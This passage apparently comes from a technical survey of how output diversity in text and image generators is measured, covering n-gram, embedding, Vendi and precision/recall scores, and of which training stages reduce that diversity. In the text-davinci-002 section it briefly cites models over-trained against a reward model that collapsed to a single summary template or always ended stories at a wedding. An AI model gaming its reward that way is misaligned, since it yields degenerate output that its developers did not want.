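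Longer texts score lower even when nothing else changes, because common words keep coming back. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, correct for this by dividing the number of distinct tokens, N, by the number one would expect if every token in the vocabulary were equally likely:

$$\mathrm{EAD} = \frac{N}{V\left[1 - \left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{C}\right]}$$

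EAD stands for expectation-adjusted distinct, V is the vocabulary size and C is the total number of tokens. If a source picks tokens uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 30,522, the size they used, its distinct-1 score falls from about 0.98 for 1,000 tokens to 0.85 for 10,000 and 0.29 for 100,000, while its EAD stays at about 1.

The correction is only approximate because real text does not use all tokens equally often. Liu and colleagues tested EAD on single tokens and found that it held steady across lengths on film subtitles but still fell with length on Twitter posts. Extending the formula to word pairs by counting every possible pair as a vocabulary entry raises V to about 930 million. The expected number of distinct pairs in 100,000 is then 99,995, so the correction almost disappears.

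Self-BLEU measures overlap between outputs. BLEU is a score from machine translation. Apart from a penalty for short texts, it is the geometric mean of the shares of a text's single words, word pairs and longer n-grams that also occur in some comparison texts. *Texygen*, a 2018 benchmark for text generators, introduced self-BLEU, which compares each output with all the others in its set S. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) writes it as

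$$\text{Self-BLEU}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \mathrm{BLEU}(s,\, S \setminus \{s\})$$

A high self-BLEU means low diversity. Each of the two answers about time shares three of its four words and two of its three word pairs with the other, so their self-BLEU, counting up to word pairs, is √(3/4 × 2/3), or about 0.71. Scores depend heavily on the longest n-gram counted. In *Texygen* (2018), one ordinary next-word model scored 0.916 when the benchmark counted up to pairs and 0.408 when it counted up to runs of five words. Adding outputs also tends to raise self-BLEU, since each text has more others to overlap with.

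Text-overlap measures cannot reliably distinguish a paraphrase from a sentence with a different meaning. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) gives two sets of four sentences about a couple, a dog and a park. One set describes somewhat different situations, including a walk without the dog, and the other mostly rewords a single sentence. One minus self-BLEU, where higher means more diverse, is 0.486 for the varied set and 0.593 for the paraphrases, so it wrongly ranks the paraphrases as more diverse.

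Zhang and colleagues also shuffled the words of sensible sentences into nonsense and found that overlap measures gave the nonsense high diversity scores. This finding follows partly from their definition of diversity, because they had instructed the language model that supplied their diversity ratings not to count nonsense as variety. It still matters for preference fine-tuning, because an overlap measure counts a base model's broken or irrelevant text as diversity and so can exaggerate how much diversity tuning removes.

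### Distance in meaning

To get closer to meaning, researchers turn each output into an embedding and average the distances between all pairs. With n outputs and cosine similarity s, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction, the mean distance is

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - s_{ij}\right)$$

Three outputs with pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 have a mean distance of 0.4. Two near-duplicates and an outlier can therefore have the same mean distance as three moderately different outputs. The mean also depends on what raises the embedding model's similarity scores, including shared topic and format, which raised the scores in Schaeffer and colleagues' test.

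Another approach asks whether the outputs contradict one another. Natural language inference (NLI) models label a pair of sentences as a contradiction, as an entailment (one follows from the other) or as neutral. Stasaski and Hearst (2022), in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, run such a model on every pair of replies in both directions and add up

$$\text{NLI diversity} = \sum_{i \neq j} v(y_i, y_j), \qquad v = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{contradiction} \\ 0 & \text{neutral} \\ -1 & \text{entailment} \end{cases}$$

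Three replies make six ordered pairs. If two are contradictions, three are neutral and one is an entailment, the score is 1. The score is a sum over the pairs, so it can only be compared between sets of equal size.

Contradiction is a better measure of diversity for replies to a remark, where people can agree or disagree, than for stories. A story about a lighthouse and a story about a bakery do not contradict each other, so the pair should score 0, the same as two loosely related sentences on one subject. Stasaski and Hearst tried counting neutral pairs as +1, but for dialogue this made the measure much worse at detecting differences in content. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), which measures diversity at successive training stages on 15 tasks, omits NLI for the coding tasks because its labels are meaningless for code.

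For pictures, the usual equivalents are two distances fitted to human judgements of similarity. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares how an image-recognition network responds to two pictures, location by location:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_{l} \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \sum_{c} w_{lc}\,\big(a_{lhwc} - a'_{lhwc}\big)^2$$

Here l indexes the network's layers, each layer has an H by W grid of locations, and a and a′ are the two pictures' normalized activations in channel c. The weights w reflect how much each channel matters to people. With one layer, one location, activations of (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and weights of 0.5 and 0.25, the distance is 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.24. Because LPIPS compares matching locations, moving the same doctor from the left of the frame to the right can increase the distance a lot, while the distance between pictures of two different doctors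 in the same pose may be small.

DreamSim instead condenses each picture into one embedding. It combines several pretrained image networks, tuned on people's choices of which of two pictures looked more like a third. The distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so a similarity of 0.7 gives 0.3. The resulting distance is less sensitive to exact position and more sensitive to subject and overall composition. To measure a model's diversity, a researcher averages either distance over pairs of pictures for the same prompt. Neither average shows what varies, so neither would reveal that a set of doctor pictures differs only in pose and background. Detecting that requires a reference set, which recall uses.

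### The Vendi score

The mean distance between pairs loses information about how the outputs group together. Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, keep that information by applying the idea of an effective number to the whole table of similarities. The calculation starts with a matrix K whose entry in row i and column j is the similarity of outputs i and j, with 1s on the diagonal. The similarity function, or kernel, must be one that never produces negative eigenvalues; cosine similarity meets this condition. The eigenvalues λ of K/n then sum to 1, like probabilities, and the score is the exponential of their entropy:

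$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\left( -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i \right)$$

Take two outputs with a similarity of 0.8:

$$\frac{K}{2} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda = 0.9,\ 0.1, \qquad \mathrm{VS} = \exp(0.325) \approx 1.38$$

This equals the effective number found earlier for a model that tells one joke 90% of the time and another 10%. Two identical outputs would score 1, and two with a similarity of 0 would score 2.

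Now take four outputs that form two identical pairs, with no similarity between the pairs:

$$\frac{K}{4} = \frac{1}{4}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \lambda = 0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0,\ 0, \qquad \mathrm{VS} = \exp(\log 2) = 2$$

The duplicates add nothing to the Vendi score. The mean distance for this set is about 0.67, because two of the six pairs consist of identical outputs. Four outputs that each have a similarity of 1/3 to the others have the same mean distance. Their eigenvalues, however, are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, which gives a Vendi score of 3.46.

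Friedman and Dieng found that one simple model for generating molecules ranked among the most diverse by average dissimilarity but last by the Vendi score. It kept producing clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules, and the clusters had little in common with one another. Average dissimilarity also levels off as the number of groups grows. For equal-sized groups with nothing in common, it is about 0.9 with ten groups and 0.99 with a hundred, while the Vendi score rises from 10 to 100.

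#### Dependence on the similarity function

The Vendi score still depends entirely on the similarities fed into it. Suppose a model gives 16 answers with 16 different ideas, and an embedding assigns every pair a similarity of 0.8 because the answers share a topic. The score is about 2.7. If the embedding assigned each pair 0.5 instead, the score would be 7.1. The score can therefore be read literally as the "effective number of distinct outputs" only when distinct outputs have a similarity near 0.

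The Vendi score also depends on the choice of kernel. A Gaussian kernel turns the distance d between two embeddings into a similarity of exp(−d²/2σ²), where the researcher picks the bandwidth σ. For two outputs at a distance of 1, a bandwidth of 1 gives a similarity of 0.61 and a Vendi score of about 1.64, while a bandwidth of 0.3 gives a similarity of 0.004 and a score of almost 2.

Friedman and Dieng's results show that the Vendi score depends heavily on the kernel. With a kernel that compares n-grams, sets of five human captions for the same picture scored an average of 4.88 out of 5. A kernel that compared meaning would probably have given a much lower score, because all five captions described one scene. With pictures, similarity between raw pixels picked up broad differences in brightness and colour, while similarity between embeddings from an image-recognition network picked up differences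 such as cat breeds. Friedman and Dieng also warn that random noise can score highly, so the Vendi score needs to be paired with a quality measure.

#### Sample size and slow convergence

The Vendi score cannot exceed the number of outputs in the sample or, with cosine similarity, the number of dimensions in the embedding. This ceiling can hide a large loss of diversity. Suppose a reference model has 1,000 equally likely and wholly dissimilar answers, and a tuned model has 100. In samples of 16, a size that *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* uses for each prompt, their typical Vendi scores are about 15.8 and 14.5, so a tenfold loss looks like a loss of 8%. Taking samples of equal size from both models is necessary but doesn't fix this, because the ceiling lowers the more diverse model's score more.

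Larger samples reduce the underestimate slowly. For a plain distribution over r categories, the entropy of a large sample of n items is about (r−1)/(2n) below the true value, by a classical approximation. With 1,000 categories and 10,000 samples, that makes the effective number of categories roughly 5% too low. Similarly, Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026), in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*, prove that the expected logarithm of the Vendi score never falls as the sample grows. On three standard image datasets, they found the score was still rising at 20,000 images.

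In the same comparison, pretrained image generators scored below real test pictures at every sample size. Farnia and colleagues suggest this is partly because a finite training set is less diverse than the population it comes from. The reference model used to measure diversity cost may therefore already be less diverse than that population before preference fine-tuning.

How quickly the Vendi score stops changing as the sample grows depends on the kernel. Ospanov and Farnia (2024) tested this in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* using increasingly large samples of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. With cosine similarity between 768-dimensional embeddings, the score had nearly settled by 5,000 photographs. With a Gaussian kernel, which has no fixed number of dimensions, it was still rising substantially at 20,000. Much larger samples are impractical because the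 time needed to find the eigenvalues grows with the cube of the sample size.

They propose a truncated score that keeps only the t largest eigenvalues and shares the leftover equally among them:

$$\lambda_i^{\mathrm{trunc}} = \lambda_i + \frac{1}{t}\left(1 - \sum_{j=1}^{t} \lambda_j\right), \qquad i = 1, \dots, t$$

If the eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 and t is 2, the truncated eigenvalues are 0.6 and 0.4. The truncated score is 1.96, compared with 3.22 for the full score. Ospanov and Farnia prove that a sample size proportional to t is enough to estimate the truncated score for any kernel. However, the truncated score cannot exceed t, and it ignores how variety is distributed beyond the t largest eigenvalues, where rare kinds of output would appear.

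An alternative is the RKE score, which equals 1 divided by the sum of the squared eigenvalues. For the two outputs with a similarity of 0.8, it is 1/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.22. Ospanov and Farnia prove that its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for every kernel. It converges faster because squaring reduces the influence of small eigenvalues, so it too is less sensitive to rare outputs. When outputs are either identical or completely dissimilar, the RKE score of the full distribution is 1 divided by the collision probability that Skobelev and colleagues used.

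### Agreement with human judgement

Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, tested diversity measures in two ways. In a temperature test, a language model wrote sets of ten responses at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2, and a good measure should rise with temperature. In a content test, crowd workers wrote either five responses with different content or five rewordings of one response, and a good measure should separate the two kinds of set. Stasaski and Hearst later ran their NLI measures on the same dialogue data. The rank correlations, where 1 is perfect, were:

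| Measure | Temperature test | Content test |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| Sentence-embedding distance | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| NLI diversity | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| NLI diversity, weighted by the model's confidence | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Human ratings | 0.81 | 0.63 |

N-gram counts were better than people at detecting temperature but far worse at detecting content. Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mostly changes the form of a text, so a measure that tracks temperature well may not track ideas. In the content test, sentence embeddings and both NLI measures in the table came close to the human raters, and the differences among the best of them were within the margin of error. People had a clearer lead on story endings, where they scored 0.85 and sentence embeddings scored 0.77.

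Even a good embedding can miss the kind of difference that matters in a specialist task. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) finds that conventional measures do not reliably detect whether solutions to a mathematics problem use different approaches. It proposes using a language model as a judge instead. The judge agreed with human labels 85% of the time, compared with 80% agreement between the human annotators, and differed from the annotators on two of the 64 cases where they all agreed.

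Judges of this kind can also be biased by the order of the options. When Zhang, Peng and Bollegala asked GPT-4o which of two sets of sentences was more diverse, it chose whichever came second 87% of the time, even after they shuffled the order. They then asked for a score for each set instead, and the preferences based on those scores matched those of trained annotators with an average accuracy of 80.6%.

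*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) compares a judge's scores with people's scores on 18 prompts. Both favored the model trained for diversity, by nearly the same average margin. The paper calls the two sets of scores highly correlated, but the correlation across the 18 published pairs is only about 0.41. Averages over many prompts therefore look more trustworthy than scores for single prompts. A larger comparison in *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) supports this. It scored 5,809 sets of ten responses with n-grams, embeddings and a judge, and the three measures mostly agreed on which generation methods were more diverse but agreed less about individual outputs.

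Human ratings of diversity are also imperfect, because the quality of the writing affects them. In pilot work, Tevet and Berant found that people rated a varied but badly written set as less diverse, so in the main study they told raters to ignore quality. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) suggests that the same effect may explain why one method did worse with its human raters than on the automatic measure. In that study, three people rated each set of five stories. When a base model is compared with its tuned version, n-gram counts overstate the base model's diversity because they include its broken text, while human raters may understate it because the writing is poor.

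## What do precision and recall add?

The Vendi score can reward nonsense because it uses only the model's outputs. Precision and recall compare those outputs with a reference set, such as human-written texts or real photographs. This set is different from the reference model in the KL penalty. Precision is the share of the model's outputs that are plausible under the reference set. Recall is the share of the reference set that the model can produce. Ideally, removing bad outputs raises precision and losing good ones lowers recall.

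Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, defined both quantities for probability distributions. Let P be the reference distribution and Q the model's. Q has precision α at recall β if there are distributions μ, ν_P and ν_Q such that

$$P = \beta\mu + (1-\beta)\,\nu_P, \qquad Q = \alpha\mu + (1-\alpha)\,\nu_Q$$

Here μ is a component that the two distributions share, ν_P is the part of the reference that the model misses, and ν_Q is the part of the model's output that is not in the reference. Many pairs of α and β satisfy these equations. Researchers who quote a single precision and recall usually mean the largest possible value of each. The largest precision is the probability that a model output is something the reference distribution could produce, and the largest recall is the probability that a reference item is something the model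 could produce.

### An example with four types

Suppose the reference contains four equally common types of joke. A base model spreads its output equally over those four types and one kind of junk. Tuned model A produces only two of the types, each half the time. Tuned model B produces all four, but one makes up 97% of its output and the other three make up 1% each.

| | Base model | Tuned model A | Tuned model B |
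|---|---|---|---|
| Largest precision | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Effective number of types | 5 | 2 | 1.18 |
| Probability shared with the reference | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.28 |

The effective number alone suggests that model A lost three of the base model's five types. Precision and recall show that one of the three was junk and the other two made up half of the reference.

Model B now almost never tells three of the four types, yet its recall is still 1 because it could produce any of them. Real tuning can have this result because the ideal distribution for RLHF never reduces an output's probability to zero. Strictly speaking, a language model's maximum recall is always 1, since it gives every possible text some probability.

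Sajjadi and colleagues' full definition does register the change. It traces a curve of precision and recall values as a weight λ varies:

$$\alpha(\lambda) = \sum_{y} \min\big(\lambda P(y),\, Q(y)\big), \qquad \beta(\lambda) = \frac{\alpha(\lambda)}{\lambda}$$

Very large values of λ give the largest precision, and very small values give the largest recall. At λ = 1, both equal the probability that the distributions share (last row of the table). By that measure, model B is furthest from the reference.

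### Estimating from samples

A real model's outputs don't come sorted into types. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, estimate the largest precision and recall from samples in four steps:

1. Draw equal numbers of reference items and model outputs, and turn each one into an embedding.
2. Around each reference embedding, draw a sphere that reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the other reference embeddings. Together the spheres approximate the region of plausible outputs.
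3. Compute precision as the share of model outputs that fall inside at least one of these spheres.
4. For recall, draw the spheres around the model's outputs instead, and compute the share of reference items that fall inside at least one.

They used k = 3, 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images, and embeddings from an image classifier. A larger k enlarges the spheres and tends to raise both scores. They tested the method on a face generator with a setting that limits variation. At the strictest setting, precision was high and recall was zero. As they relaxed it, recall rose and precision fell.

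The weakness of this method is its sensitivity to outliers. Suppose that embeddings are positions on a line and k is 1. The reference items are at 1, 2, 3 and 10, and a model's outputs are at 1.5, 2.5 and 20, the last of which is junk. Its nearest neighbour among the outputs is 17.5 away, so its sphere stretches from 2.5 to 37.5 and includes the reference item at 10. Recall is therefore 1, even though the model produces nothing close to 10. If tuning removes the junk output and changes nothing else, recall drops to 0.75. Removing a bad output then looks like a loss of diversity, a confusion that recall is meant to prevent.

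In *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020), Naeem, Oh and colleagues point out that models tend to produce many unrealistic but varied outputs, which inflate recall in this way. Their alternative, coverage, is the share of spheres around reference items that contain at least one model output. In the example, coverage is 0.75 with or without the junk. They also replace precision with density, the average number of reference spheres that each output falls in, divided by k. Density is less sensitive to outliers in the reference, but it can exceed 1. In the example it is 1.33, even though one output in three is junk.

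Coverage also falls when a type becomes much rarer. With 10,000 reference items, 10,000 outputs and k = 5, model B's coverage would be about 0.38 if the four types were well separated. Its estimated recall would stay much higher, because each sphere extends to a neighbouring output, so the spheres around its few examples of a rare type are larger.

### Why two numbers?

The most widely used score for image generators has been the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which summarizes quality and variety in one number. It treats each set of embeddings as a normal distribution, with mean μ and covariance Σ, and computes

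$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_P - \mu_Q\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_P + \Sigma_Q - 2(\Sigma_P \Sigma_Q)^{1/2}\right)$$

In one dimension, the FID formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the reference has a standard deviation of 1, a model with the right mean scores 0.25 whether its own standard deviation is 0.5 or 1.5. An FID score therefore does not show whether a model's outputs vary too little or too much.

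Sajjadi and colleagues found the same problem with real photographs. Their reference set contained five classes of image from a standard dataset. They compared it with a set that had only four of those classes and a set that had all five plus an extra one. The two sets had similar FIDs, but the first had lower recall and the second had lower precision. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared two sets of generated faces, one of good quality with moderate variety and the other varied but nearly all distorted. Their FIDs were almost equal.

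### How reliable are the estimates?

*Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) reports simple tests of six pairs of measures on artificial data. Fourteen tests checked whether a measure behaved broadly as intended, and nearest-neighbour recall and coverage each passed only five. Coverage passed but recall failed a test in which nine of ten clusters shrank at the same time, much as three types of joke did in model B. No diversity measure passed another test, in which one broad cluster replaced two separate ones.

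Räisä and colleagues conclude that none of these measures can show whether a model is good in absolute terms. This objection doesn't rule out measuring a diversity cost, which compares two models, but it does make the size of the cost hard to interpret. They also found that scores depended on dataset size, in many cases even at around 10,000 items.

The choice of k can also affect the size of a measured difference. *SOL* (2026) compares two ways of sampling from the same text model, with web text as the reference. The better method led in coverage by about 1.9 percentage points in the main test, but by only 0.25 points when the spheres reached the tenth nearest neighbour (k = 10).

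Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, tried to make the scores meaningful on their own. Their version of coverage counts the outputs inside each reference sphere, up to a maximum of k. They then calibrate the result so that a score of 0.4 means the outputs cover the reference as well as a set of 40% good and 60% bad samples would. Before calibration, model B would score about 0.28, the same as the probability it shares with the reference.

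All of these scores still depend on the choice of embedding, which Salvy and colleagues describe as an open question. Naeem and colleagues found that networks trained on ordinary photographs could give misleading results for handwritten digits and pictures of sound. They recommend using a network with random weights for pictures far from the trained network's data.

### From images to language models

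Earlier trials of separate precision and recall scores for text had used only small models. Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*, applied Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' method to Llama-2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and to Mistral, Vicuna and Pythia models. They gave each model the first ten words of web articles and collected 4,000 continuations. They compared these with 4,000 real articles, using k = 4 and embeddings from GPT-2 Large, an older language model.

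The chat models had higher precision and lower recall than their base versions. Across random seeds for generation, the standard deviation of a model's scores was about 0.005 for precision and about 0.011 for recall. MAUVE, a single score that compares generated text with human text, was similar for base and chat models, so it did not show the trade-off between quality and variety.

The result doesn't isolate the effect of preference fine-tuning. The chat versions of Llama-2 had been through both SFT and RLHF, and Vicuna is a Llama-2 model fine-tuned on example instructions and answers. Using web articles as the reference also favours base models, because the articles resemble their training data. A chat model therefore loses recall when it stops writing like a random web page, even if no user wants such pages.

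A second experiment partly answers that objection. Le Bronnec and colleagues asked models for biographies and compared them with 6,637 summaries from Wikipedia articles that the site's editors had marked as high quality. The base models again had higher recall. With one example biography in the prompt, Mistral's chat model kept writing about the same few scientists, chiefly Marie Curie. Adding examples raised the chat models' recall until it levelled off, which suggests that they could still produce some of the missing variety. But the base models also wrote many poor biographies, and stray outputs can inflate recall, so coverage would have been a useful check.

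The method can also compare two models by using one model's outputs as the reference for the other's. On 50 creative writing prompts, Mistral 7B Instruct had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.83 against Llama-2 70B Chat. Nearly everything Mistral wrote resembled something from the larger model, but it did not cover the larger model's full range. Reversing the roles should, by definition, swap the two scores, and Llama's precision of 0.82 and recall of 0.98 were close to that.

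These scores pool answers to many prompts, so they are a weak measure of per-prompt diversity. A model that always continued a given opening the same way could still score well if its continuations varied enough between openings. Le Bronnec and colleagues found that the estimates settled at about 3,000 samples, far more than the 16 outputs per prompt that Kirk and colleagues used.

### Temperature and recall

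Raising the temperature can lower recall. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* explains this by the small number of tokens that can sensibly come next at most points in a text. It proves that at temperature t

$$\beta(\lambda) \le \frac{1}{\lambda} \cdot \frac{|S|}{V^L}\, e^{ZL/t}$$

where S is the set of texts that the reference distribution can produce, V is the vocabulary size, L is the length in tokens, and Z is the largest gap between the model's raw scores for two tokens. As the temperature rises, the exponential shrinks towards 1. The limit then approaches the valid share of all possible token sequences, divided by λ, and that share is almost zero.

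Suppose that at each step 100 acceptable tokens split 99.9% of the probability equally, and 49,900 unacceptable tokens split the rest equally. At temperature 1, a 100-token text has about a 90% chance of containing only acceptable tokens. Raising the temperature to 1.5 lowers the acceptable tokens' total probability at each step to about 92.6%, and the chance of a fully acceptable text to about 1 in 2,000. The extra variety is almost all errors, which recall does not count.

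The paper tested this on writing two two-digit numbers and their product modulo 97, a task where every valid output is known. As the temperature increased, recall rose at first, then fell, eventually to zero. For short stories and programming problems, recall rose little or not at all before falling.

For programming, the paper defines recall more loosely, as the chance that at least one of 100 programs is correct minus the chance that a single program is correct. After reinforcement learning on feedback from running code, Llama 3.1 models scored higher on precision and lower on this version of recall. The lower recall does not necessarily mean the models lost variety, because a model that solved every problem at the first attempt would score zero, however many different solutions it could write.

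### What should the reference be?

Recall measures different things depending on the reference data. With human data, it measures how much of human output the model can also produce. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) shows why such a score needs a human baseline.

*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* reports that 2,000 uses for a rope from one group of people covered 88.9% of another group's answers. Across ten combinations of model and temperature, the models' answers covered an average of 35.2%, or about 40% of the human level. With a different embedding, the models reached about 34% of the human level. These figures compare models with people, so finding a diversity cost would also require the same scores from before tuning.

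Precision and recall are measured against human data, which has gaps. A good output unlike anything in that data lowers precision, and covering a group that the data underrepresents adds little to recall. Le Bronnec and colleagues suggest calculating precision and recall separately for each group.

If the base model's outputs are the reference, recall measures how much of the base model's range remains after tuning. This is closest to a diversity cost, but recall also falls when tuning removes junk. In the four-type example, model A's recall is 0.4 against the base model's outputs and 0.5 against the original reference. The choice of reference would matter less if base models closely matched human writing. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) argues that base models estimate the distribution of human replies in a conversation, and that later training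 alters that estimate.

A third option is a target population, the range of outputs a developer thinks the model should cover. Suppose two of the four types make up 80% of what a model's users want. Model A's recall is then 0.8 if it kept those two and 0.2 if it kept the other two, but its effective number of types is 2 either way.

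## How much diversity do language models lose, and at which training stage?

In the most detailed measurements, two fully tuned 7-billion-parameter models kept little more than a third of their base model's variety in meaning across responses to the same prompt. Most of the loss came during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), before preference fine-tuning began. Early commentators nevertheless blamed RLHF, partly because they were mistaken about how OpenAI had trained one well-known model.

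### The dispute over text-davinci-002

In November 2022 the pseudonymous researcher janus published *Mysteries of mode collapse* on the forum LessWrong. The essay compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When janus asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 gave almost the same reply each time at a temperature of 1, saying that the question has no one answer. Many of the tokens in these replies had probabilities above 99%. When janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97.

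Raising the temperature to 1.4 barely changed the replies about bugs, and at 1.9 they became nonsense. janus also rewrote part of a reply and let the model continue from there. The model often returned to the same conclusion, once with a final sentence that matched the original word for word.

The essay's original title attributed this behaviour to RLHF. Within two weeks janus added a correction, because several credible sources had reported that OpenAI did not use RLHF to train text-davinci-002. It later emerged that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on highly rated samples, a form of SFT that uses ratings to choose the examples. The essay still contained evidence that RLHF can cause the behaviour, because it also described two models that OpenAI had trained too hard against a reward model. One wrote its summaries of Reddit posts to a single template, with recurring misspellings. The other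 was rewarded for positive sentiment, and its stories always ended up at a wedding party.

In March 2023, other researchers at Conjecture, the company where janus had done this work, tried the number prompts on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and did not find the preference for 97. Across four prompts, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the tuned models. The researchers argued that nobody had given a strong reason why RLHF should cause more collapse than other fine-tuning. They had first used davinci as the base model, as janus did, until readers pointed out that the tuned models came from a different one, code-davinci-002.

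Four prompts are too few to settle much. One commenter also objected to using next-token entropy as the measure. A model that ends every story with a wedding may still word each step in many ways, so its token-level entropy could look normal. Resolving the dispute would require comparing models from successive stages of the same training process, with measurements of whole outputs as well as single tokens.

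### RLHF compared with SFT

Kirk and colleagues ran the first controlled comparison in 2023. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries to produce the SFT model. They then fitted a reward model to about 64,000 human comparisons and trained the SFT model against it, with a KL penalty weight of 0.05, to produce the RLHF model. They scored 16 summaries per post from each model for variety of wording (EAD), distance in meaning (sentence embeddings) and contradiction (NLI).

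RLHF greatly reduced per-prompt diversity in wording and meaning. Across-prompt diversity also fell on both measures, but by much less. The NLI scores did not differ meaningfully in either case, so the RLHF summaries of a post were more alike in wording and content without contradicting each other any less. This is not very surprising for summaries, because good summaries of the same post should not contradict each other.

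Kirk and colleagues also tested using the reward model without reinforcement learning, by drawing 16 summaries from the SFT model and keeping the highest-scoring one. Summaries of different posts chosen this way were at least as varied as the SFT model's own, in both wording and meaning. Selecting for reward therefore doesn't by itself make answers to different prompts more alike, and the small loss of diversity across prompts must come from the reinforcement learning. The main differences between RLHF and SFT also appeared in several sizes of OPT, an older family of base models.

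In initial experiments on models trained to follow general instructions, Kirk and colleagues saw no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF. They suspect the measures were unsuitable, because they work best on outputs of about a sentence. These answers were much longer, and RLHF made them longer still. RLHF may also not have reduced diversity in these models, and the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

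Raising the weight of the KL penalty lowered both per-prompt diversity and the quality of the summaries. This cannot hold at every weight if training works as intended, because a large enough penalty would keep the model close to the SFT model, which is more diverse. Either diversity recovers at weights higher than those tested, or training did not reach the objective's optimum.

The study used the SFT model as its baseline, so it did not measure whether SFT itself reduces diversity. Slocum and colleagues still cite it, in slides for their paper on diverse preference learning, to support the claim that SFT models do not lose diversity.

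Laura O'Mahony and colleagues measured each stage in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024). They trained a series of models in a controlled setting and measured the diversity of next-token predictions separately from that of finished outputs. SFT and reward-based fine-tuning affected the two differently. A stage's effect on token probabilities is therefore not a reliable guide to its effect on the finished texts, which supports the commenter's objection in the dispute over text-davinci-002.

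### Three lines of training from one base model

By 2026, researchers had blamed SFT for the loss of diversity in reasoning, DPO for the loss in storytelling, and the reward step for the loss in creative tasks more generally. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (April 2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras asked whether the training data might explain the disagreement. They used the published checkpoints of Olmo 3, which cover three lines of training from the same 7-billion-parameter base model.

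Models in the Think line write out their reasoning before they answer. For SFT, the developers used about 2.3 million examples of worked reasoning generated by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They then ran DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs, followed by RL with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty.

The Instruct line answers directly. Its SFT stage started from the Think line's SFT model instead of the base model and used about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, including several versions of GPT. The Instruct line then went through DPO on about 260,000 pairs and the same kind of reinforcement learning.

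The third line, RL-Zero, skips SFT and DPO and applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Its six versions differ in the kind of reward and the length of training.

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 models, including the base model, on 15 tasks in summarization, programming, reasoning, instruction following, creative writing and questions on which people's values differ. For most tasks, they sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. They removed any written-out reasoning and scored only the final answers.

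Their main measure is the mean distance between the embeddings of answers to the same prompt. The table shows how much each stage changed it, in percentage points of the base model's value, averaged over the 15 tasks:

| Line of training | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Base diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

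DPO, the preference fine-tuning stage here, removed about a tenth of the diversity that remained after SFT in the Think line and more than a third in the Instruct line. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to SFT having already left the Think model with little diversity to lose.

The Instruct line's 38-point loss at SFT is a net figure. Its SFT stage started from the Think SFT model, which had already lost 62 points, and training on broader data recovered 24 of them. The Instruct SFT model was more varied than the Think SFT model on 13 of the 15 tasks. SFT therefore first narrowed the model and then widened it, which fits the finding by Skobelev and colleagues that SFT moves a model towards the variety of its training data, whether the model starts out more or less varied than the data.

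The averages combine tasks with very different results. In the Instruct line, DPO lowered diversity by 63 points on a test of predicting a program's output, but by only 2 points on a set of varied requests from real users. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO raised diversity by 21 points and reinforcement learning then lowered it by 37.

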